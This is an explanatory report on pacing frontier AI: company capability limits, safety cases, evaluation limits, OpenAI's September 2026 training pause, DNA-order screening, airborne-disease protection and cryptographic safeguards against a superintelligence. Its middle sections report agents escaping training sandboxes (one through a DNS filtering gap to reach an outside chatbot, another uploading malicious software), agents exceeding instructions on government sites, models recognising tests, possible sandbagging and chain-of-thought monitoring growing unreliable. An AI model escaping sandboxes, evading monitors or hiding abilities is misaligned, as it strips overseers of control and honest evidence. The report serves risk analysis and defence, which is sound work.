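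Even so, perplexity has two advantages over computing power as the basis for a limit. More efficient pretraining would let a developer evade the treaty's cap on computing power but not a limit on perplexity, because a better algorithm lowers the loss. Developers can also estimate loss before a large training run. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's final loss on internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A company could therefore cancel a planned run that would probably cross a limit.

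### What perplexity misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December and published the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good answers or completed tasks. Kaplan compared loss with an index of general capability, on which a higher score is better. The Japanese site oaoage lists the figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

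| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 scores 15.5 points more than GPT-4o at the same loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, but o3 beats it by 12 points. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress between those two models.

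Pachocki admits that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering perplexity, and proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". The two companies therefore disagree less than it first appears. They have yet to settle which other measurements to use and how much weight to give perplexity.

Developers could also manipulate the score by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test, both of which affect it, as Kaplan notes. A company under a limit would want its model to look worse, so it might leave out training data that resembles the test while keeping the model strong elsewhere. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because each company measures loss on its own code. Even if companies were honest, only the slopes of their curves could be compared. OpenAI's curve may be uneven, since the company changed how it divides text into tokens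 after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Kaplan still worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. That seems plausible, since a model rewarded for results can learn to get them in ways its developers never intended.

Kaplan would rather combine measures of general capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are more directly relevant to takeover but harder to quantify. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much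 access as its internal risk assessors have.

### What the proposal leaves open

Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to those that don't. Pachocki goes slightly further on enforcement. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), he proposes that companies agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims.

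A limit "relative to people" also needs a scale that covers both people and AI. Perplexity is unsuitable. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that even quite small models predicted text better than people did, although the models were far worse at most other things.

Other measures share part of this problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has units of constant size, so nobody can say that one advance in AI was twice as large as another. Loss is related to capability but not proportional to it, much as reaction time is related to intelligence in people. The lack of constant units matters little for a simple limit, because a company needs to know only whether a model has passed it. It matters much more for a rule about how far AI may exceed human ability, because applying that rule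 requires measuring the distance.

### How the case for a model's safety changes

How a company can show that its safeguards are adequate depends on how capable its model is. *Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen, 2024) sets out the options. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Regulators in several older industries, such as nuclear power, already require safety cases.

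A developer can argue that a weak model is unable to cause a catastrophe. If experts try hard to get useful help with a bioweapon from the model and fail, it probably cannot cause that kind of catastrophe. Once the model can help, the developer has to show instead that filters, monitors and restricted access would prevent the harm. Testers can check this by attacking the safeguards themselves or by instructing a model to attack them.

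If a model might defeat every safeguard, the developer must argue that it is trustworthy and would not try. This is much harder to support, because a model only pretending to be trustworthy would behave equally well in ordinary tests. Clymer and colleagues also consider a later stage, in which people rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned their trust. For the risk of takeover, the argument from control stops working at the takeover threshold, where developers must rely on what Carlsmith calls motivation control instead of option control.

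Company frameworks describe in some detail how to move from relying on a model's inability to cause harm to relying on control measures. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines two levels of dangerous capability. Models at the "High" level need adequate safeguards before release. Models at the "Critical" level also need them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough. Anthropic made the same move in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people making weapons of mass destruction.

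The frameworks offer much less on whether a model can be trusted. For models that reason well enough to undermine human control if nobody watches them, the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework propose automated monitoring of the reasoning the model writes down. For models that could evade this monitoring, the framework proposes only further research. This accurately reflects the state of the science, but it leaves the framework with no tested safeguard for the models that matter most here.

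Competition also weakens these promises. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an earlier promise to stop training, alone if necessary, whenever its safeguards fell behind. Both decisions are understandable for companies that fear losing to a less careful rival, but they are also the best argument for Altman and Brockman's view that companies must share the same limits.

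### Whether developers can still measure capability

To argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, a developer needs tests that a dangerous model would pass and a harmless one would fail. Developers are running out of such tests. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, is typical. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the highest possible score without cheating is about 93%.

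METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, uses longer tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed over 80% of METR's tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, but the upper end of the confidence interval was 60 hours because METR had too few tasks hard enough to find the model's limit.

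Harder tasks would help for a while. If METR added fifty 32-hour tasks and timed two experts on each, the experts would need 3,200 hours in total. KIberblick reports METR's finding in November 2026 that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year, and models would go from managing 12-hour tasks to managing 32-hour tasks in about five months.

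Anthropic has already had to use its researchers' opinions in place of a test. Opus 4.6 did so well on the tests meant to rule out the next level of danger that the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level colleague working remotely, and they said no. Their view is informative because they use the models every day, but outsiders have good reason to want more than employees' word.

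Outside reviewers can supply evidence about whether a company has crossed a limit only if they are free to publish what they find. In October 2026 METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The same conflict would arise at every step under limits shared across companies, because evidence that a company has crossed a limit may also be useful to its rivals.

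Models can also recognise when they are being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of conversations in one set of automated tests. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test reveals little about how it behaves at other times. It might also fail on purpose to hide an ability, which would undermine the argument from inability.

These problems affect the one threshold that OpenAI has described. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. At present that largely means reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Pachocki conceded in September that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" (quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning than its predecessor,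 and has more control over what it does write. The companies may therefore be close to the first limit before they have agreed on it. Pachocki suggests that they stay at that limit until they have a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI has stopped training twice because its safeguards had failed. The first pause followed a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where developers train and test a model. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources into safety.

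Despite the improvements, an agent that OpenAI had told to look up information escaped from a training sandbox on 20 September. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 describes the escape in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's statement of 25 September, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The agent first used the search tool it had been given, then tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used that gap to contact a public chatbot outside the sandbox.

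OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company blocked the route at two layers of defence. It also paused training and evaluation of its latest models, along with any other use of them that involved tools. ChatGPT and the developer API kept running.

Other incidents added to the pressure. Hours before announcing the pause, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future.

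The title of OpenAI's statement suggests that the company thought its models were at or near the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development in that case, so the pause fits the company's written rules. But the immediate cause of the pause was an accident rather than a measurement of capability, and a limit on perplexity would not have closed the gap in the sandbox.

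Altman and Brockman later wrote that OpenAI had paused "at a real competitive cost", without giving a figure. The losses included the training run, which OpenAI decided not to restart. It planned a new run with more alignment measures. The original run's reward system had already penalised this kind of escape, but the agent escaped anyway. This is small but worrying evidence about how far models can be trusted, because it shows that penalising a behaviour in training does not guarantee that a model will avoid it.

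Anthropic slowed some of its work because of accidents with its own models. After reviewing more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had escaped from badly configured test environments run by outside partners. In one, a model uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement-learning environments and paused non-essential training. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for a slower pace that month, and Altman had agreed.

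No government made the slowdown binding. President Trump had just agreed with President Xi of China to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI therefore decided for itself when to stop and what would justify restarting. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the upgrades the company made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient, so only weeks earlier it had misjudged what was needed.

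The pause is still evidence for company limits, since it shows that a leading developer will give up time and a training run for safety. The method works tolerably well for models that do limited damage when they escape, but it would be a poor way to discover that a model had reached takeover level. Reviewers who learn of an escape after 18 minutes can repair the sandbox, but may not be able to recover a model that has copied itself elsewhere by then.

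### What company limits need, withstand and fail against

A company can stop training without using AI, although it may need AI below takeover level to test and monitor its models. Like the treaty, company limits can protect against AI of any capability if every leading developer stops in time. Once a model exists, today's safeguards can be expected to hold only if it is below takeover level, because no company yet has a reliable way to show that a more capable model can be trusted. Company limits fail if the chosen measure of capability misses a dangerous ability, if a company misjudges its own safeguards under commercial pressure, or if one capable rival refuses to stop.

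## Screening DNA orders and protecting people from airborne disease

Training caps and company limits are meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model. If they fail, the world needs defences against what the model might do, such as starting a pandemic or helping a person to start one. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can refuse to make the genes of dangerous microbes, but only if they recognise the danger. Masks, filters and lamps can keep microbes out of people's lungs, including microbes that nobody has seen before.

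### How suppliers screen orders

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it back. Some laboratories can make DNA on site with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser. Either way, synthesis turns a design on a computer into physical material. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) call this step the main chokepoint for preventing misuse.

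*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how suppliers usually screen DNA orders. Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, checking both the DNA and the protein it encodes. If the match is close enough, the supplier reviews the order. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether the stated research makes sense, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

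Screening DNA orders is fairly cheap. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent. Free screening software has cut the cost for small suppliers.

### The test with AI-designed proteins

Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, but a protein's danger depends on what it does. AI tools can now design proteins that differ from natural ones in sequence but may still work the same way. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues tested whether screening would catch such designs and published the results in *Science* in October 2025.

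Researchers used open-source AI to create over 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. The variants existed only as computer files. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reports that thousands of them passed undetected. The team then helped the software's makers update it. In a second trial, the systems caught 97% of the variants that seemed most dangerous, GlobalSpec reports. That figure is not directly comparable with the first result because it leaves out the other variants.

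Nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have worked. A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins as stand-ins, suggests that current design tools struggle to make a protein that works and that the updated software fails to flag. This is reassuring about today's tools, but it is weak evidence about the tools of a few years from now.

Much of the same team then tested the systems on short pieces of DNA, which give the software less to recognise. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, cut 5,505 of the AI-designed variants, along with 1,036 harmless sequences, into pieces of between 25 and 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA). They scored each system by its Matthews correlation coefficient, which rewards catching dangerous sequences and penalises false alarms:

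MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that the system labels correctly. FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of dangerous sequences it misses. A perfect system scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. If a system screens 100 dangerous and 100 harmless sequences, it scores 0.8 for labelling 90 of each correctly and 0.5 for labelling 75 of each correctly.

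Two of the four systems worked well on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. Scores at 50 nucleotides ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a supplier's choice of software matters a lot. The team shares the detailed data only on request because it could help an attacker.

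Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the updated software works against widely used design tools, but would become useless if AI could design working proteins that barely resembled natural ones, which current tools seem largely unable to do. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* also expects screening to restrict access to pandemic agents for many years, though better protein design "will gradually undermine its effectiveness".

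Suppliers could instead screen for what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because physics and chemistry allow only a small share of possible proteins to work, and recommends starting with toxins, the easiest case. No supplier can yet use such a system on real orders. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind has tried adding a hidden watermark to proteins its AI designs, which would give suppliers something to check for. This helps only if the designer uses a tool that adds a watermark.

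### Who has to screen in late 2026

Few DNA suppliers are legally required to screen orders yet. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy, NSTM-6, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy binds buyers, requiring anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check its customers, screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and report flagged orders. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

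The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, which carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, but the rule does not apply to the many machines already in use. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall raised this gap and that the bioengineer Drew Endy doubts NIST will have enough money for the work.

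California has gone further with a law, signed on 30 September, that forbids companies to sell DNA or benchtop machines in the state to any customer unless they follow the 2024 federal screening framework, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). The penalty is up to $5,000 a day. The law sets no general starting date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, as most Californian laws do. The text on GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) delays the framework's stricter requirements until October 2027 and ties the state to the 2024 version, which the federal government replaced five weeks after the governor signed the law.

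Elsewhere, most rules are voluntary or unfinished. Britain has guidance that nobody enforces, though in August ministers were considering a law, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). Mehta and Hopkins expect the European Union to adopt mandatory screening in 2027, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. New Zealand's bill has stalled. China and India have no national policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI say they screen orders.

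Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so, and the count gives small and large firms equal weight. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American rules could plausibly cover about half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, as Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) explain in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. Even if that happens, a determined buyer could still look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

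### A plan that does not depend on recognising the pathogen

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a different approach in 2025. *The four pillars* argues that defenders can't prepare a remedy for every possible weapon, because there are too many weapons and a clever attacker can defeat any particular drug. Soviet scientists, for example, worked on a strain of plague that resisted more than 15 kinds of antibiotic.

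To kill people, a pathogen must get into their bodies. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, a follow-up to the plan, calls this a "powerful constraint that we can exploit", and attributes more than 95% of biological risk to attacks on people instead of crops or the environment. The plan's first two pillars are therefore physical: protective equipment and cleaner air in buildings. The others are early detection and rapid development of vaccines and drugs. Masks and filters help protect people until those vaccines and drugs are ready.

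Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of human extinction from a biological catastrophe at 1–3% in our lifetimes. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Snyder-Beattie about the plan, reports that the team believes it could cut this risk by at least half. Both figures are judgements, because there is no data on events of this kind. The case for physical protection doesn't depend much on them, because the same equipment would be useful in a natural pandemic.

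### Respirators

An N95 respirator, a disposable mask that seals against the face, must filter out at least 95% of test particles about the size that is hardest to filter. More particles usually leak in around the seal than pass through the filter. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted N95 cuts the particles the wearer breathes in to a tenth, while a full-face respirator can cut them to a fiftieth.

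Trials in hospitals have been less encouraging. Loeb and colleagues (2022), in *Medical Masks Versus N95 Respirators for Preventing COVID-19 Among Health Care Workers*, assigned about 1,000 staff to one type of mask or the other. Covid infected 10.5% of the surgical-mask group and 9.3% of the N95 group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The staff wore the masks at work and could catch the virus at home, so the trial measured the effect of part-time use more than the quality of the filter. But governments should expect part-time use unless people are very frightened.

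Governments also need to stockpile the respirators before an outbreak. In March 2020 the American national stockpile held roughly 12 million usable N95s, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. Reusable rubber respirators would be easier to stockpile, because each can last for years with occasional new filters. Fifty million of them, at about $30 each, would cost $1.5 billion and might be enough for the people who keep food, water, electricity and hospitals running. But many reusable models let breath out through an unfiltered valve, so they protect the wearer better than they protect people nearby.

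### Clean air and far-UVC light

Cleaning the air in a building protects people who forget their masks. Suppose an infected person releases G infectious particles an hour into a room of volume V, and fresh or filtered air replaces the room's air λ times an hour. If the air mixes well, the concentration settles at:

C = G / (λV)

Raising λ from 2 to 6 therefore removes two-thirds of the particles. This needn't be expensive. Dal Porto and colleagues (2022) tested a home-made cleaner, built from a box fan and ordinary furnace filters for under $100, and measured 600 to 850 cubic feet of clean air a minute. At the lower rate, one cleaner adds 4.5 air changes an hour to an 8,000-cubic-foot classroom.

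Field evidence supports the same conclusion. Buonanno and colleagues (2022) compared more than 10,000 Italian classrooms during the Covid pandemic and estimated that mechanical ventilation cut the risk of infection by at least 74%. Only 316 of the classrooms had it, and schools with ventilation may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the true effect could be smaller.

Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres. It damages microbes in the air but barely penetrates skin, so lamps can stay on while people are in the room. Eadie and colleagues (2022) put five lamps in a room-sized chamber with three air changes an hour and sprayed bacteria into it. The lamps cut the level of live bacteria by 98.4%, the same reduction as 184 extra air changes an hour. They stayed within American exposure limits for skin.

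That is far more than any fan could achieve, but fewer bacteria do not necessarily mean less illness, and researchers have yet to show that far-UVC prevents outbreaks in ordinary buildings. The lamps also produce some ozone, which can irritate the lungs, so rooms still need ventilation. Fixtures have typically cost from several hundred to a few thousand dollars each, so equipping every school and office would be expensive. Neither lamps nor filters do much to protect someone sitting directly in front of a person who is coughing.

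### How many people need protection

A simple model shows how much depends on coverage. Let R0 be the number of people that one case infects when nobody takes precautions. Suppose that in a share c of their contacts with others, people wear protection that blocks a share e of particles both on the way in and on the way out. On average each side of a contact lets through 1 − ce, so one case now infects:

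R = R0 × (1 − ce)²

An outbreak shrinks if R is below 1. Suppose a very contagious disease has an R0 of 8 and protective equipment blocks 95% of particles. If people wear the equipment in half of their contacts, R is about 2.2 and the outbreak grows. If they wear it in 80%, R falls to about 0.46 and the outbreak dies out. Better equipment can't make up for low coverage, because even perfect protection in half of all contacts would leave R at 2.

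The formula assumes that everybody is equally likely to be wearing protection at any moment. If the same people always wear it and the rest never do, the unprotected go on infecting each other, and the result is much worse:

R = R0 × (1 − c + c(1 − e)²)

| Coverage (c) | Everyone wears protection in this share of contacts | This share of people always wear it, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 4.0 |
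| 80% | 0.46 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

If the same people always wear masks and the rest never do, 80% coverage is not enough, and the outbreak starts to shrink only above about 88%. A committed minority who refuse masks could therefore sustain a very contagious disease, which is a good reason to clean the air in shared buildings as well.

Both versions assume that people mix at random, that the disease spreads only through the air, and that halving the particles someone inhales halves the chance of infection. They also assume that people are protected at home, where they are least likely to wear a mask. In practice, coverage would probably not stay as high as 80% for long.

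Under those assumptions, coverage matters more than the attacker's cleverness. If a designer doubled R0 to 16, 80% coverage in the first version would still bring R down to 0.92. Making the pathogen deadlier, or resistant to every vaccine and drug, would not change R. An attacker would do better to find a route of harm that masks don't block, such as contaminated food or water, or a disease that insects carry. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., 2024) warns of hypothetical "mirror" bacteria that could infect crops and animals as well as people, and respirators can't protect crops. A capable AI might also attack by non-biological means, so one undefended route may be enough.

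### What AI can speed up

*Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that how AI could improve biological defences deserves at least as much attention as the threats it creates. Vitalik Buterin makes a similar case for AI-built defences in general. AI below the takeover threshold is enough for much of this work.

AI could detect an outbreak earlier. If cases double every three days, an outbreak found 12 days sooner is one-sixteenth the size. Laboratories can read all the genetic material in a city's sewage without knowing what they are looking for, but someone then has to pick out a new pathogen from billions of harmless fragments. In 2025, American researchers released METAGENE-1, a model trained for this purpose on 1.5 trillion letters of DNA and RNA from wastewater. Designed proteins could also help by capturing a microbe so that a sensor can identify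 it, as *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* explains.

AI could also design vaccines and treatments faster, but design is already the quick part. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, on 18 December, so an AI that designed it instantly would have shortened the process by only two days. AI might save much more time with a pathogen less familiar than a coronavirus, by finding which part of it a vaccine should target.

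Most of those eleven months went on physical work. Volunteers had their two doses four weeks apart, and their immune systems needed time to respond. The main trial enrolled 30,000 people and could not show whether the vaccine worked until enough of them caught Covid. Factories had to make the doses, fill the vials and ship them. Better planning could shorten some of these steps, and governments could accept weaker evidence in an emergency, but greater intelligence would not remove the wait for an immune response.

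The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a threat. If an outbreak doubled every three days and nothing slowed it, a single case would become more than eight billion in 99 days. Real epidemics slow down well before that as they run out of people to infect, but the potential for such rapid growth is why masks need to be stockpiled and filters installed before an outbreak. AI can help design better masks and filters, but it can't install filters in a million buildings in a week.

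### What these defences need, withstand and fail against

DNA screening needs no advanced AI, although AI below takeover level could help suppliers judge what an unfamiliar sequence does. Screening can stop a person or AI that relies on today's design tools and has to buy from suppliers that screen. It fails if one capable supplier does not screen, or if AI learns to design dangerous proteins that don't resemble anything in the databases.

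Physical protection against airborne disease doesn't need AI either. It could work against a pathogen designed by an AI of almost any capability, perhaps even a superintelligence, because the particles still have to reach someone's lungs. It fails if too few people have protection when the outbreak begins or if people stop using it, and it doesn't protect against an AI that attacks by another route.

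## Layered security meant to hold against a superintelligence

Masks and air filters rely on physical limits that intelligence can't remove. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025), Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at the American policy institute RAND, propose building other defences on similar limits. They hypothesise that computation, information theory and physics constrain even a superintelligence, and that engineers can turn those constraints into safeguards. This contradicts a common view that only another superintelligence could stop one. They do not expect any safeguard to be perfect, but they hope to make attacks slow, resource-intensive and hard to hide.

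The method comes from computer security, where engineers start with a threat model, a precise statement of what the attacker can do. They then choose building blocks that rest on mathematics or physics, combine them by fixed rules, and add working practices that people find tolerable. The method treats a superintelligence as another attacker to model, far more capable than a human hacker but still bounded.

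### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate the idea with a story in which Alice wants to send Bob a secret message and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. AIvan becomes more and more capable, until it can discover new physics, and the defenders add layers of security in response.

At first, AIvan can find keys stored on a computer. Alice and Bob move the keys offline, so AIvan has to reach a device with no network connection or get a person to carry the keys out.

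Computers also give off faint radio signals as they work, and a sensitive receiver can sometimes pick up secrets from them. The second layer is therefore a Faraday shield, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves but doesn't stop information from leaving on a memory stick or with a visitor.

AIvan could instead attack the encryption, but trying every key is hopeless if the key is long enough. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit in an ordinary computer. Even if each guess used only that minimum at the temperature of deep space, a full search would use all the energy the Sun gives off in 10^20 years. A quantum computer would need only about 2^128 steps, but one machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still take about ten trillion years.

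These figures assume that AIvan has to guess the key, but a large quantum computer could exploit the mathematical structure of much of today's encryption to find the key without guessing. As a third layer, Alice and Bob adopt post-quantum encryption, which rests on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. AIvan might discover a way, so they finally turn to the one-time pad.

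### Why the one-time pad needs no assumption about computing power

A one-time pad is a list of random letters, as long as the message, that only Alice and Bob have. With the letters numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, Alice adds each letter of the pad to the matching letter of the message, and subtracts 26 if the total is 26 or more. Bob reverses these steps to recover the message.

Suppose the message is HOLD and the pad is XMCK, so AIvan intercepts EANN. It can try all 456,976 four-letter pads in an instant, but this only produces every possible four-letter message once. The pad ZPJJ, for example, decrypts EANN to FLEE. Since every pad was equally likely, EANN gives AIvan no reason to prefer HOLD to FLEE.

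The same holds for a message m of any length n. Whatever the message, the chance that a random pad turns it into a particular ciphertext c is 26^−n. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(m | c) = P(c | m) × P(m) / P(c) = 26^−n × P(m) / 26^−n = P(m)

The ciphertext therefore gives AIvan no information about the message except its length. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s. The proof holds however fast AIvan computes and however much mathematics it knows, because the missing information isn't in the ciphertext.

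The proof assumes that the pad is random and secret, and that Alice and Bob never reuse it. If they use a pad twice, AIvan can subtract one ciphertext from the other, which cancels the pad and leaves the difference between the two messages. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages in the 1940s because a Soviet office had printed pages of its pads twice. Alice and Bob also have to exchange a pad as long as all their future messages combined, by a route AIvan can't watch. This is practical for an embassy but not for someone visiting a shop's website for the first time.

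Secrecy doesn't protect Bob from forgery either. If AIvan correctly guesses that the message is HOLD, it can work out the pad and send CXGO instead, which Bob will decrypt as FLEE. Alice can prevent this by using extra random letters to compute a tag that AIvan can forge only by luck. AIvan's remaining options are to steal the pad, watch Alice write the message, or persuade Bob to reveal it.

### RSA-896 and encryption that depends on difficulty

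Most encryption gives a weaker guarantee. In RSA, a widely used system from the 1970s, the recipient publishes a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone can encrypt with N, but decrypting requires the primes. N contains all the information needed to find them, so RSA is safe only while finding them takes an attacker too long.

Factoring 270-digit numbers became much quicker in September 2026. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit primes whose product is a 270-digit challenge number, which Weis factored with Anthropic's model Claude. A computer can check the answer in a tiny fraction of a second by multiplying the primes. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that finding them took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (the work of 30 AI chips for a year). That is equivalent to about 1,100 chips running for the whole ten days. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude,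 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the chips were otherwise idle and that the previous record had lasted just over two weeks.

Claude helped to adapt existing software that uses the number field sieve, the fastest known method for ordinary computers. The work it requires grows roughly as:

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

| Size of N | Work compared with RSA-896 | GPU-years at the same efficiency |
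|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 |
| 1,024 bits | 30 | 900 |
| 2,048 bits | 3.5 × 10^10 | 10^12 |
| 3,072 bits | 10^17 | 4 × 10^18 |

An organisation with 10,000 such chips could therefore factor a 1,024-bit number in about a month. A million chips would need about a million years to factor a 2,048-bit number, the usual size today. The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) gives the same ratio for 2,048 bits and attributes the year's records to faster engineering, with no mathematical breakthrough.

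The table holds only as long as attackers have no better method, and in some cases they don't need to factor N. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* describes a method researchers found in September for forging RSA signatures without finding the primes. The forgery is practical against 1,024-bit keys and makes larger keys weaker in some uses. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, then made it easier both to forge 1,024-bit signatures and to factor the keys. Keys of 2,048 bits remained secure.

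On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They haven't named the systems and see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they existed before the models found them. No AI, however capable, could find such a weakness in a properly used one-time pad.

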